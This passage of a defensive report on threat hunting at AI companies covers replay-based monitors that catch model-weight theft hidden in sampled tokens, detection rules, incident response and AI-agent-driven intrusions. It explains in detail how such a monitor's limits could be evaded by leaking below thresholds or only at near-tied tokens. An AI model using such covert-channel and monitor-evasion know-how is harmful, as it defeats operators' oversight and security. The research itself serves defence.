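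Rinberg and colleagues propose checking how the server produced each answer rather than how the answer reads. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every possible token, and the server picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. The random choices come from a seed, a number that a computer expands into a series of random-looking numbers. Another machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. If the company logs prompts, answers and seeds, a trusted machine can rerun the prompts with the same seeds and look for tokens that differ from the logged answers.

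Replaying an answer takes less compute than generating it. The trusted machine already has the full text, so it can check every token in a single pass, which typically handles 3 to 10 times as many tokens a second as generation. It can also check only a random sample of messages. If 1 percent of messages carried stolen data, a sample of about 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. Including at least 100 of them with the same confidence would take a sample of 12,460.

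The method depends on several things that an intruder might attack:

- The trusted machine must run an honest copy of the model and software.
- The logs must contain what the server actually sent, and the intruder must be unable to edit them.
- The intruder must be unable to predict which messages the trusted machine will check.
- The intruder must be unable to choose the seeds.
- No other route out, such as the timing of messages, may be open.

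These assumptions give hunters a list of things to check. A missing log entry or a message with no recorded seed could be a fault or a sign that someone is hiding traffic from the replay. A bug or a software update on the inference server can also cause mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the same system can find faults.

Replaying also requires keeping customers' prompts and answers. To limit the intrusion, Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change frequently, and looking more closely only at accounts whose count passes a threshold.

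### The security game and its limits on theft

Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game to calculate how much could leak. A random string of n bits stands for the weights. The attacker on the server sees this string and a random seed, then writes an answer of limited length. A checking rule, called the warden, examines the answer and the seed, then flags the answer or lets it through. If it gets through, the attacker's accomplice tries to work out the string. The attacker wins only if every bit is right.

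The warden is "(α, ε)-exfiltration secure" if it flags an honest answer with probability at most α and no attacker can win with probability more than ε above that of a blind guess, which is 2^−n. The game represents the weights as a random string, which assumes they can't be compressed. Brown and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption, so a careful defender should set n to the size of the weights after compression.

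The most general bound comes from counting the answers the warden would accept. If it would accept 1,024, the accomplice can tell apart at most 1,024 strings, so the answer carries at most 10 bits. This holds for any attacker, even if the attacker and accomplice both know the seed.

Two other bounds assume that the accomplice does not know the seed. In the researchers' experiments, only about 2 percent of positions in an answer allowed a real choice, which they model as a choice between two tokens. Let p be the share of positions with a choice (0.02) and q the number of acceptable tokens at each (2). An attacker with too little time to search for unusually favourable answers can leak at most slightly more than p × log₂ q, or 0.02 bits per token.

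The remaining bound applies if a trusted system releases the randomness for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token. Rinberg and colleagues present it as the tightest, but its printed formula gives about 0.86 bits per token when p is 0.02 and q is 2, far looser than 0.02. They also warn that both bounds simplify reality, because an attacker might find prompts that leave more positions open.

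For practical use, they built a classifier that labels each token. It first estimates how likely the token is with that seed, allowing for small errors in the calculation. It then checks the token's rank among the model's own scores. The rank helps because the likelihood estimate gave about 0.1 percent of honest tokens the worst possible score.

| Label | Test | Most information one token can carry |
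|---|---|---|
| Safe | Likely with this seed | Log₂ of the number of tokens that would pass at that position; zero if only one would |
| Suspicious | Unlikely with this seed, but highly ranked by the model | 3 bits if the cut-off is the top 8 |
| Dangerous | Unlikely with this seed and ranked low | About 16 bits |

The sum of these limits over many answers is the most information an attacker could send without using a token the classifier would reject. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers cut the information an attacker could get out to less than 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise be, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

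The paper gives the false positive rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. For a service that produces 100 million tokens a day, the first rate could mean up to a million false hits a day, and the second would mean 10,000. Analysts could not examine even 10,000 by hand, so the company needs a way to combine the results.

### Why honest servers produce mismatches

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) develops a way to combine weak evidence from many answers. The method first has to account for mismatches between an honest server's answers and the replay. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. GPUs may change the order when they handle a different number of requests at once. The difference matters only if two tokens are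 almost tied. If the server's final scores for two tokens are 7.3001 and 7.3000, the replay may rank them the other way round.

In tests on four models, only 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens differed for this reason, but 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one such token, so an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless.

Rounding rarely causes a mismatch when the leading token is far ahead of the second, a gap the researchers call the margin. On honest servers, 10 to 40 percent of tokens differed at the narrowest margins, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent at the widest. A mismatch at a wide margin is therefore much better evidence of tampering than one at a narrow margin.

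### How the evidence adds up

For each answer, the monitor records whether there was any mismatch and whether there was one at each of six increasingly wide margins. Each of these seven events counts at most once per answer, so the method does not need to assume that the tokens in an answer are independent.

The researchers then calibrated the monitor for each model. They used 125 answers from an honest server to choose the margins and another 125 to measure how often each event happens without an attack. Because 125 answers can easily contain fewer events than usual by chance, they calculated q, a cautious upper limit on each event's rate without an attack. An event that never occurred in the second 125 answers would still get a q of about 5.6 percent. To lower q to 2 percent, they would need about 359 answers without a single event.

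Each event has its own evidence score, which starts at 1. After every answer, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose q is 0.02 and λ is 25. An answer with the event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 25 × 0.98, or 25.5, and an answer without it multiplies the evidence by 1 − 25 × 0.02, or 0.5. Five answers without the event therefore more than cancel one with it.

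If an honest server produces the event exactly 2 percent of the time, the average factor is 0.02 × 25.5 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. A gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching £200, however long the game lasts. By the same mathematics, known as Ville's inequality, the evidence against an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 times its starting value.

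The monitor averages the seven scores and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. If the seven limits are correct, the chance that an honest server ever causes an alarm is at most 0.5 percent. The researchers allowed another 0.5 percent for the chance that at least one limit is too low, for a total of 1 percent over the whole period of monitoring. An ordinary test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, repeated on 100 independent days, would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

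The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers, so an answer cannot influence its own weight. λ is zero unless the event has been happening more often than q. It never exceeds 0.5/q, so no answer can reduce the evidence by more than half. When the excess over q is small, the evidence grows slowly. For example, if q is 2 percent and the event has been happening 4 percent of the time, λ is about 1. Each event then doubles the evidence, and each answer without one lowers it by 2 percent. At that rate, one score would need roughly 670 answers to grow from 1 to 200.

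### Results on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two kinds of simulated attacker. One did not know the seed and could not predict which mismatches would look like rounding errors. The other knew the seed and sent data only where the leading tokens were almost tied. For each test, the researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers from a pool of 250 answers.

The monitor caught the less informed attacker in every stream on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no alarm in any honest stream. Its results against the better informed attacker depended heavily on the model and on how fast the data leaked.

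| Model | Bits leaked per token | Streams with an alarm within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069 / 0.0182 / 0.0357 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 / 0.0258 / 0.0474 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096 / 0.0238 / 0.0464 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068 / 0.0165 / 0.0304 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. They produced about three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two models, including more at wide margins, which made it easier for the attacker to hide. The researchers hypothesize that a tiny rounding difference might have a larger effect in these models by changing which parts they use, but four models are too few to separate this from other differences between them.

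The researchers also tested Rinberg and colleagues' classifier with a simple rule that raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. The rule never caught the less informed attacker, whose tokens were only suspicious, but it raised an alarm in every honest stream. This shows that the rule is bad, but Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed it. They let the company decide when to raise an alarm, and their limits on leakage already count the suspicious tokens.

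Real services may be noisier than these tests, in which the servers handled one request at a time. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and found that the answers split at about 5 percent of points. With a Llama model on their own machine, the figure was 0.2 percent. The models differ, but the researchers attributed much of the gap to conditions on a shared service. More noise would raise q and make a careful thief harder to catch.

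On the other hand, 250 answers are a tiny part of a full theft. If an attack keeps an event's rate even slightly above its limit, the evidence will eventually grow, but a thief who stays below every limit can continue indefinitely. Companies could lower these limits by calibrating on far more than 125 answers. For example, an event that never occurred in 10,000 honest answers would have a q of about 0.07 percent. Even then, the monitor could not detect a thief who exactly reproduced the honest pattern of mismatches.

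The 1 percent limit on false alarms also holds only while conditions match those during calibration. A new model version, different hardware or a change in what customers ask may require recalibration. The server must be clean during calibration, or the monitor will treat an existing leak as normal.

### What a slow leak can still carry

At 0.0258 bits per token, a rate the monitor caught on Qwen3-32B, sending 2 terabytes would take about 6 × 10^14 tokens. A reader of Rinberg's post put the traffic on OpenAI's API at 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, counting both prompts and answers. If a tenth of those tokens were answers, the theft would have to use every answer for nearly two years. Compressing the weights by 16 to 100 times would reduce that to between one and six weeks. The theft would take much longer in practice, because the thief can use only the answers that accomplices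 receive.

The same leak is fast enough to send a small secret before the monitor detects it. At this rate, the monitor took a median of 85 answers to raise the alarm on Qwen3-32B, and the attacker could have sent nearly 1,000 bits by then. A 256-bit key needs about 10,000 tokens, or 22 answers of the length in the experiment. Even the less informed attacker could have sent a key in about three answers on that model, where the monitor took a median of nine to catch it. These figures may overstate how much an attacker could leak, because the researchers calculated how much each attack could carry and did not measure what an accomplice recovered.

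A small secret can also give access to a large one. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights and then needs only the key. Because the backup is large, hunters may detect the copying in the backup system's traffic, even if the inference server shows nothing unusual. Research secrets can be nearly as short as keys, so their size also gives them little protection. It is safer to keep keys and passwords off inference servers where possible and to replace the rest often, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

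## How does a hunt improve detection and response?

A hunt improves detection when hunters turn a useful search into a rule that runs automatically. It improves response by showing responders how far an intrusion has spread before they try to end it. But some recent attacks have moved so fast that the first steps of a response have to be automated.

### What a hunt leaves behind

The hypothetical AI company's hunt, which turned up an unfamiliar background service on three of its 4,000 GPU machines, has all four of the usual products:

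| Product | Example from this hunt | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed intrusion | The service on three machines | Incident responders |
| New detection rule | An alert when an unapproved program installs a service | The analysts who handle alerts |
| Gap in telemetry | 12 machines that sent no records because their logging program had crashed | The cluster's administrators |
| Weakness to fix | An engineer's account that could install services on every machine | The team that grants access |

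Fixing the weakness may help more than the rule, because an intruder who steals an engineer's password could then no longer install a service.

### Turning a query into a rule

The hunters' original query would make a slow rule because it counted how many machines ran each service, which required a full day's list from the whole fleet. A faster rule looks for the installation itself, which on Linux usually means writing a small file that describes how to start the service.

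Sigma is an open format for detection rules. Each log-search product has its own query language, so teams write a rule once in Sigma and use a converter to translate it. A simple version of this rule looks like this:

```yaml
title: Unapproved background service on a training machine
status: experimental
description: A program other than the update tool wrote a service file
tags:
  - attack.persistence
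  - attack.t1543.002
logsource:
  product: linux
  category: file_event
detection:
  selection:
    TargetFilename|startswith: '/etc/systemd/system/'
    TargetFilename|endswith: '.service'
  update_tool:
    Image: '/opt/fleet/updater'
  condition: selection and not update_tool
falsepositives:
  - An administrator repairing a machine by hand
level: high
```

The "logsource" lines name the records to search, in this case file changes on Linux machines. The "selection" lines match a service file in the usual folder, and "update_tool" matches the program the company uses for approved changes. The condition raises an alert if "selection" matches and "update_tool" does not. The tag ending in "t1543.002" is ATT&CK's number for Linux services.

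Before using the rule, the team runs it on the past 90 days of records. Suppose it raises 270 alerts, or three a day, of which an installer for GPU drivers caused 240, administrators 27 and the intruder three. Catching the intruder's activity proves little because the hunters designed the rule around it, though missing it would have revealed a mistake.

The team adds an exception for the driver installer, which leaves 30 alerts in 90 days. The exception covers only the services that the driver is supposed to install, because an intruder could hide behind an exception for everything the installer writes.

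Next, testers simulate attacks by installing a harmless service on 20 machines in several ways. The rule catches 14. Of the six it misses, four are in another folder that Linux starts services from, and two are on machines whose records never arrived. Adding the folder to the rule fixes the four, but only the cluster's administrators can fix the other two. The team then needs a new test, since it has tuned the rule to these 20 attacks.

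A staged attack can also expose a rule that doesn't work at all. If the converter uses the wrong name for a field in the company's records, the rule will match nothing and raise no alerts, just as a working rule would on a clean network.

Finally, the team sets a date to review the rule, perhaps in six months, and names someone to do it. If the update tool moves to another folder, the team should review the rule sooner. Otherwise, the next approved update could raise an alert on all 4,000 machines.

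Rules about particular attack tools may go out of date sooner. Security Arsenal, a security company's blog, offers an experimental rule for detecting AI programs that carry out attacks. It is meant to detect behaviour, but it matches the commands that start specific programs, and an attacker can replace those programs. One attacker switched from the AI attack platform CyberStrikeAI to a modified version of another, ARTEX, within about a month, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Language models can draft new rules quickly, but the team still has to test them.

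### Why a coverage map can mislead

Many teams keep a coverage map, a copy of the ATT&CK table in which they colour each technique they have a detection rule for. The map can help them choose the next hunt, because a technique that their likely attackers use but that has no rule is a good candidate.

A coloured cell may represent very little coverage, though. With the new rule, the company could colour "Create or Modify System Process", but the rule covers only Linux, while the technique also applies to Windows, macOS and containers. A company with one rule for each of ATT&CK's 227 techniques could colour the whole table and still have no rule for many of the 479 sub-techniques.

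Coverage can also be incomplete within a single sub-technique. Suppose a rule matches two of five equally common ways to carry out an attack, 80 percent of machines send the necessary records, and analysts correctly handle 90 percent of the alerts. The chance of catching the attack is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 29 percent. The sub-technique's cell on the coverage map would be the same colour if the chance were 95 percent.

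A more accurate map would give the share of machines covered and the date and result of the last staged attack. It would also leave cells blank for work that attackers do outside the victim's network, such as renting servers, because no rule inside the network can detect it. An AI company needs a second map for ATLAS, because ATT&CK has no cell for some attacks on models, such as using a model's answers to copy its abilities.

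### Removing a patient intruder

If the company's responders immediately deleted the suspicious service and reset the engineer's password, they would reveal that someone is looking. An intruder with other ways in could then switch to access that the responders have not found.

Microsoft's incident responders joined one case on its 123rd day. Expert Insights' *Trusted IT Tools Were All Attackers Needed* (2026) reports that the attackers entered through an IT services provider and moved around with a management tool the victim already trusted. To collect credentials, they put malicious files on the domain controllers, the servers that check passwords in a Windows network. Defenders would have needed to delete those files, then reset the passwords the attackers already had, and separately close the route through the provider. Resetting the passwords first would have let the files collect the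 new ones.

Responders facing a patient intruder usually work in this order:

1. They establish the full extent of the intrusion. They trace each known machine and account forwards and backwards, and repeat the search until it turns up nothing new.
2. Meanwhile, they avoid alerting the intruder. They copy evidence quietly and discuss the case outside the company's email, which a group like UNC6508 may be reading.
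3. They remove every foothold together by cutting connections, disabling accounts, ending open sessions and deleting any keys the intruder added.
4. They rebuild the affected machines from clean copies, and create new credentials only on machines they trust.
5. For several weeks afterwards, they search for signs that the intruder has returned.

Several footholds are much harder to remove than one. If responders have an independent 90 percent chance of finding each of five footholds, they have only a 59 percent chance of finding all five. Unit 42 investigated an attacker who used AI agents to set up overlapping footholds in login keys, cloud identities, build systems, container settings and small cloud programs that run on demand. Unit 42 recommends "synchronized containment".

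### When to stop waiting

Waiting lets responders find more footholds but also gives the intruder more time. A rough calculation can help them decide. Suppose, for illustration, that acting today has a 40 percent chance of missing a foothold, that another week of investigation would reduce this to 10 percent, and that an intruder who keeps a foothold has a 50 percent chance of eventually stealing the weights.

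Acting today then carries a 20 percent risk of theft (0.4 × 0.5). If w is the chance that the intruder steals the weights during the week, waiting carries a risk of

w + (1 − w) × 0.1 × 0.5

The two risks are equal when w is about 16 percent, or 2.4 percent a day. If the intruder has only been reading email and the risk is 1 percent a day, waiting is safer, with a total risk of about 11 percent. If the intruder has started copying the weights, the responders should act at once.

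The company can also make waiting safer by lowering the egress limit on the machines that hold the weights, which slows a theft. An intruder may mistake the slower connection for an ordinary network problem, but is much more likely to notice a disabled account.

### What changes when the victim trains AI models

Rebuilding machines can mean interrupting a training run. If the company's 4,000 machines have eight GPUs each, at $2 per GPU-hour, an idle day wastes about $1.5 million. Managers may want to finish the run first, but they should weigh that cost against the risk of waiting. It helps that the machines are identical, because the company can restart them all from one clean template.

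A training run normally resumes from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through. If the company saves one every four hours, it loses at most four hours of training. Before using a checkpoint, the responders need to know that the intruder hasn't altered it. Some checkpoint formats can contain code, so a tampered file could give the intruder access to the rebuilt machines.

Responders can reliably check whether the intruder altered a model by comparing its hash with one that the company recorded before the intrusion and stored out of the intruder's reach. A hash recorded later may come from a model that the intruder had already altered. Checking 500 one-terabyte checkpoints at two gigabytes a second would take almost three days, so the responders start with those that the company is about to use.

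API keys are easier to replace, but the order of the steps matters. Microsoft warns that a LiteLLM gateway may hold its own master key as well as the providers' keys, and that a thief with the master key may be able to create new keys after the company cancels the old ones. In the RAGFlow case, replacing the keys before rebuilding the altered server would have given the attackers the new keys. Cancelling keys also cuts off any customer applications that use them, so companies need a quick way to issue replacements.

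A company can't recall or cancel stolen weights. Even if it pays a ransom, like the one demanded from the healthcare company that lost its model, it can't check that the thieves have deleted every copy. Responders can still stop a copy that is in progress, work out which version the thieves took, and replace any passwords or keys stolen with the weights.

### Attacks that take hours or minutes

A week of quiet investigation is too slow to stop an attack that finishes within hours. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes how the attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign to collect credentials in under six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed errors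 and changed internet addresses without human help.

The six-hour campaign took thousands of credentials from other organisations. CyberInsider reports that Google separately found an attackers' server running a platform called Recon, which held more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Morris also describes this as a separate discovery in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, so the 23,800 figure is not a count of what the campaign took.

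ARTEX is an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out security tests. In October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on recovering from "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use ARTEX and similar tools. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reports that attackers have used ARTEX to gain high-level privileges in under three hours, with AI costs of up to $1,500 for some campaigns. A lone professional could afford that, although this excludes the attacker's time.

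One person can also attack many organisations at once. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a CrowdStrike report on VAPOR PANDA, a group linked to China. A human operator directed ARTEX agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The agents shared information, changed course when blocked and avoided machines with EDR.

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), Microsoft's account published in December, describes an even faster intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider. About seven minutes after the first command investigators could recover, the attacker was searching subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes, the attacker had put web shells (small programs for controlling a server through its website) on three more servers.

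The attack may have taken longer than seven minutes. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that its timings exclude any preparation before the first recorded event. The company contained the intrusion within a few hours of that event. The compromised servers contacted a CyberStrikeAI console, but Microsoft could not tell how the person and the AI had divided the work. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw similar habits in seven other intrusions.

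Some figures on attack speed have little to do with AI. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites Mandiant's finding that the median time between a break-in and the handover to a second criminal group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the first group had started installing the second group's malware in advance.

SiliconANGLE reported that by September, Google had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly moving to autonomous multi-agent systems. Defenders have to plan for fast attacks either way, because a stolen password is equally useful whether a person or an agent took it.

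### Contain first, then hunt

A hunt that runs once a day has about a 0.5 percent chance of starting during a given seven-minute attack. An alert is also too slow if an analyst takes 15 minutes to open it. Fast attacks therefore need automatic containment, which ends a login session, blocks a connection or isolates a machine as soon as a detection rule matches.

Automatic containment makes false alarms more expensive. The service rule raised a false alarm about every three days, even after tuning. If each one isolated a training machine and stopped the whole run for two hours, the company would waste about $1.3 million of GPU time a month. An intruder who understood the rule could also trigger it to disrupt training. A cheaper response is to end the session that installed the service and block new connections out of the cluster, without interrupting traffic between training machines.

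The block has to cover the whole group of machines. At the internet provider, the first server's direct connections to the outside failed, so within minutes the attacker found another server that could connect out and sent the traffic through it.

Egress limits still protect large models from fast attackers, since an intruder limited to 1 gigabit a second could send out less than 3 percent of a 2-terabyte model in seven minutes. These limits don't protect passwords and API keys, so it makes sense to contain access to those automatically.

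Automated containment can alert a patient intruder, so one option is to reserve it for actions that could cause serious harm within minutes, such as reading many secrets at once or starting a large transfer of weights. If an unfamiliar service has been present for three weeks with little activity, responders can investigate it properly before containing it.

Hunting then looks for what containment missed. Isolating the provider's first server would have left the web shells on the other three. Hunters would start from the isolated machine and list every server it had contacted, every account it had used and every file it had sent elsewhere. They should also use network records to search machines without EDR, because VAPOR PANDA's agents tended to choose those machines and EDR cannot isolate a machine it isn't installed on.

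Fast attackers also leave patterns that hunters can use. The attacker at the internet provider kept changing accounts, service names and network settings after failed attempts. A hunter could look for a server that tries five different database accounts within two minutes. A faulty program might do the same after a settings change. An attacker could avoid the search by slowing down, but that would give the defenders more time. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* that Amazon executives similarly see attackers who move quickly and blend in but whose tools can leave recognisable traces.

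### Measuring a hunting programme

Managers want to know whether hunting is worth its cost, but a team can improve most of the obvious metrics without making the company safer.

| Measure | How a team could game it |
|---|---|
| Hunts completed | Split one hunt into five |
| Intruders found | Count minor malware that antivirus software would have removed |
| Detection rules written | Write a separate rule for every known malicious file |
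| ATT&CK techniques covered | Write one weak rule for each |
| Average dwell time | Avoid searching for old intrusions |
| Time from discovery to containment | Record the discovery late |
| Weaknesses fixed within 90 days | Report only the easy ones |
| Share of planted attacks found | Plant easy attacks, or tell the hunters when to look |

Good hunting can even raise average dwell time. Suppose a company has found three intruders, after two, three and four days. Its hunters then find a fourth who had been there for 300 days. The average rises from 3 days to about 77, although the company is now safer. This example doesn't show whether hunting finds such intruders often enough to justify its cost.

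Planted attacks are the best of these measures because someone knows which attacks the team should find. People outside the hunting team should choose the methods and dates, and include some attacks that no existing detection rule covers. Measuring improvement requires many planted attacks, since a team that finds 12 of 20 one quarter and 14 of 20 the next may not have improved.

Managers can also test whether a hunt's improvements lasted. Six months later, they can repeat a staged attack to see whether the new rule still raises an alert, check whether the 12 previously silent machines are sending records, and try to install a service with an ordinary engineer's account.

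## Does hunting find intruders that alarms miss?

Hunting finds some intruders that alarms miss, but nobody has measured how often. The most direct evidence comes from US government hunters, who have reported finding intruders by hand, and from companies that found a Chinese espionage tool by scanning their backups. Other evidence is harder to interpret. The best-documented discovery of recent years came from an alarm, and the usual statistics do not separate hunting from other ways of finding intruders. Some of the main sources sell hunting services.

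### The State Department's own alarm

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigated major security incidents. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in. A flaw in Microsoft's checks made the forged tokens work for almost any organisation's mailboxes. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

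State's analysts noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed. They saw odd access to the mail system on June 15, and the next day a rule they had written, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. After three years of dealing with unusual mailbox access, they had listed every application that opened mailboxes and recorded how each normally behaved, so that a departure would raise an alert. The activity could have been harmless, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that Friday.

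An alarm started this investigation, so it was not a hunt. But the rule behind the alarm came from the kind of work hunters do, so the case is good evidence for turning a team's knowledge of its own network into detection rules, and weaker evidence for searching by hand. Hunters from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, were already working at State on a routine visit and switched to incident response after the alerts. They may have been searching other systems, so this doesn't show that they missed anything.

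The rule also relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. State had paid for it and Commerce had not. Microsoft told Commerce on June 23 that it had been breached, and later records showed that the group had first reached Commerce's data 17 days earlier, on June 6. Microsoft then turned on the extra logging but could not supply older records because it had never collected them. Buying the log would not have been enough, because it also had to be analysed, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations did so in detail.

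Microsoft's own search became much easier once it cancelled the stolen key. No legitimate system was using the key any more, so every new attempt to sign a token with it came from the intruders. Microsoft had no such trace to follow when it tried to learn how the intruders had obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses but still did not know nine months after the discovery.

### BRICKSTORM and machines without EDR

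Alarms are least useful on machines that cannot run security software. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign against US law firms, technology companies and other businesses. Google and Mandiant attribute the campaign to suspected Chinese groups. The intruders installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on appliances, devices such as firewalls that run their manufacturer's own software and usually cannot run EDR. The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days.

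CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the NSA and Canada's cybersecurity centre, gives a timeline for one victim. The intruders were on a web server by April 11, 2024, and copied a database of accounts from a domain controller that day. On April 12 they reached a second domain controller, in the internal network. From there they moved to the server that manages the organisation's virtual machines, where they installed BRICKSTORM. They kept access until at least September 3, 2025, almost 17 months later. A hunter who started then with 90 days of logs would have had no record of how they got in.

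Mandiant never saw the intruders reuse a malware file or control domain across victims, so searching for known traces would have been little help. It therefore published steps for hunting by behaviour, starting with an inventory of every appliance, including any that staff had meant to retire. The table shows some of these hunts.

| What hunters look for | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent cause |
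|---|---|---|
| An appliance's management address contacting an unfamiliar internet address | Appliances normally contact only their manufacturer | A manufacturer's new update server |
| An appliance logging in to a Windows machine | Appliances rarely need to | A VPN appliance looking up user accounts |
| A copy of a virtual machine that holds passwords | The intruder can read its files without turning it on | An administrator's test or backup |
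| An account created and soon deleted on the server that manages virtual machines | The intruders did this when installing BRICKSTORM | Temporary access for a repair |

In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruder copied a domain controller and deleted the copy 28 minutes after starting. The original probably had security software installed, but that software never ran on the copy because nobody switched the copy on. The only evidence was in the virtual-machine server's log.

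Mandiant knows of "multiple customers" who found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups with YARA rules, which match patterns in a file's contents. These searches needed no alarm, so they count as hunts under the broad definition, although some practitioners would call them matching. The scans could find malware that intruders had deleted from the original machine, because the backup still held a copy. But someone had to find and study the malware before anyone could write the rules.

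This is evidence that searching works, but Mandiant does not say how many customers scanned their backups and found nothing, or how many of those had an intruder anyway. Mandiant also sells incident response and advertises its services beside the article, which is a reason for caution about its advice to hunt. There is much less reason to doubt that the malware is real, since CISA analysed 11 samples.

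VPNCentral's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls* reports that the security company Volexity was investigating unusual traffic from another victim's storage appliance when it uncovered an intrusion that had lasted at least 18 months. Volexity made the discovery during an incident response engagement in September 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026). The case shows the value of following up odd network traffic, but it is closer to response than to hunting because the investigation began with a warning sign.

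Intruders can also change their tools after defenders learn to find them. In September 2025, they replaced BRICKSTORM on some backup appliances with a new backdoor, GRIMBOLT. Google does not know whether they planned the change or reacted to investigators. A scan for BRICKSTORM files could miss GRIMBOLT, but both used the same control channel, so a hunter examining the appliance's connections could still have found the new backdoor.

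### A hunt that found no intruder

In July 2025, CISA (2025) published the results of a hunt with the US Coast Guard at a US critical-infrastructure organisation. The hunters found no sign of an intruder but did find several security risks. Anvilogic's *CISA Finds Cyber Hygiene Gaps in U.S. Infrastructure Network* (2025) lists inadequate logging, insecurely stored credentials, poor separation between parts of the network and shared administrator accounts.

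Robert M. Lee argues that the purpose of hunting is to find gaps, and by that standard this hunt succeeded. But an ordinary security audit would also find most of those weaknesses, and it does not need people trained to recognise a spy. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, calls many of them "low hanging fruit" in *CISA and USCG Identify Areas for Cyber Hygiene Improvement* (2025). The poor logging also makes the hunt's main result less reassuring, since an intruder could have acted without leaving a record.

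### What government hunters report

Maxam and Davis interviewed their 11 hunters at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA and the Coast Guard. From the interviews, they reconstructed a seven-stage process. An organisation asks for a hunt, sometimes after an intelligence tip. The team agrees what to search, gathers intelligence and prepares its tools. On site, it runs two searches at once, one checking automatic alerts for known traces and the other looking by hand for unusual behaviour. It then reports its findings, or calls in responders if it has found an intruder.

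Seven of the 11 interviewees had found an intruder on a hunt, and none of their examples came from automatic alerts. One team lead said analysts had found intruders using the victim's own software tools or exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to defenders). Another interviewee estimated that alerts and intelligence accounted for "maybe a tenth" of discoveries.

These interviews come closest to answering the question because the hunters searched networks where the customer's own alarms could already have caught intruders. This may also explain why the hunters' alerts found so little. If the customer's security team had loaded the same known traces into its own tools, it would already have dealt with most of the matches. The interviews suggest that searching by hand adds something to alarms, but they do not show that it could replace them.

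Seven of 11 is a share of people, not hunts, so it does not give the chance that a hunt will succeed. Colleagues who worked on the same hunt may also have described the same intruder. The interviewer was a former colleague of most of the people interviewed, and all of them described their own work from memory. Some of their hunts began with intelligence suggesting that an intruder might be present, which improves the odds of finding one.

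The hunters spoke frankly about their difficulties, which makes the study more credible than a vendor's success stories. The table lists the problems that at least three people raised.

| Problem | People who raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No good way to judge a hunter's skill | 6 | Certificates and training courses proved poor guides |
| Too little automation | 6 | Estimates of the automated share ranged from none to 35 percent |
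| Missing data | 5 | A team installed its sensors on the first day of a two-week hunt |
| Instructions too detailed or too vague | 4 | A checklist asked about a VPN on a network that had none |
| Staff turnover | 3 | At times, at most a third of a team had been on more than one hunt |

Some teams solved the data problem by installing sensors weeks before they arrived, but they had no good way to measure success. The usual goal is to shorten the time an intruder spends in a network, but these teams may never return to the same network, and intrusions may be too rare for them to learn much from the figures.

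Surveys are less helpful because they mostly cover whether and how organisations hunt, as the 2017 SANS survey did. This information does not show how many intruders hunting finds.

### What dwell time can show

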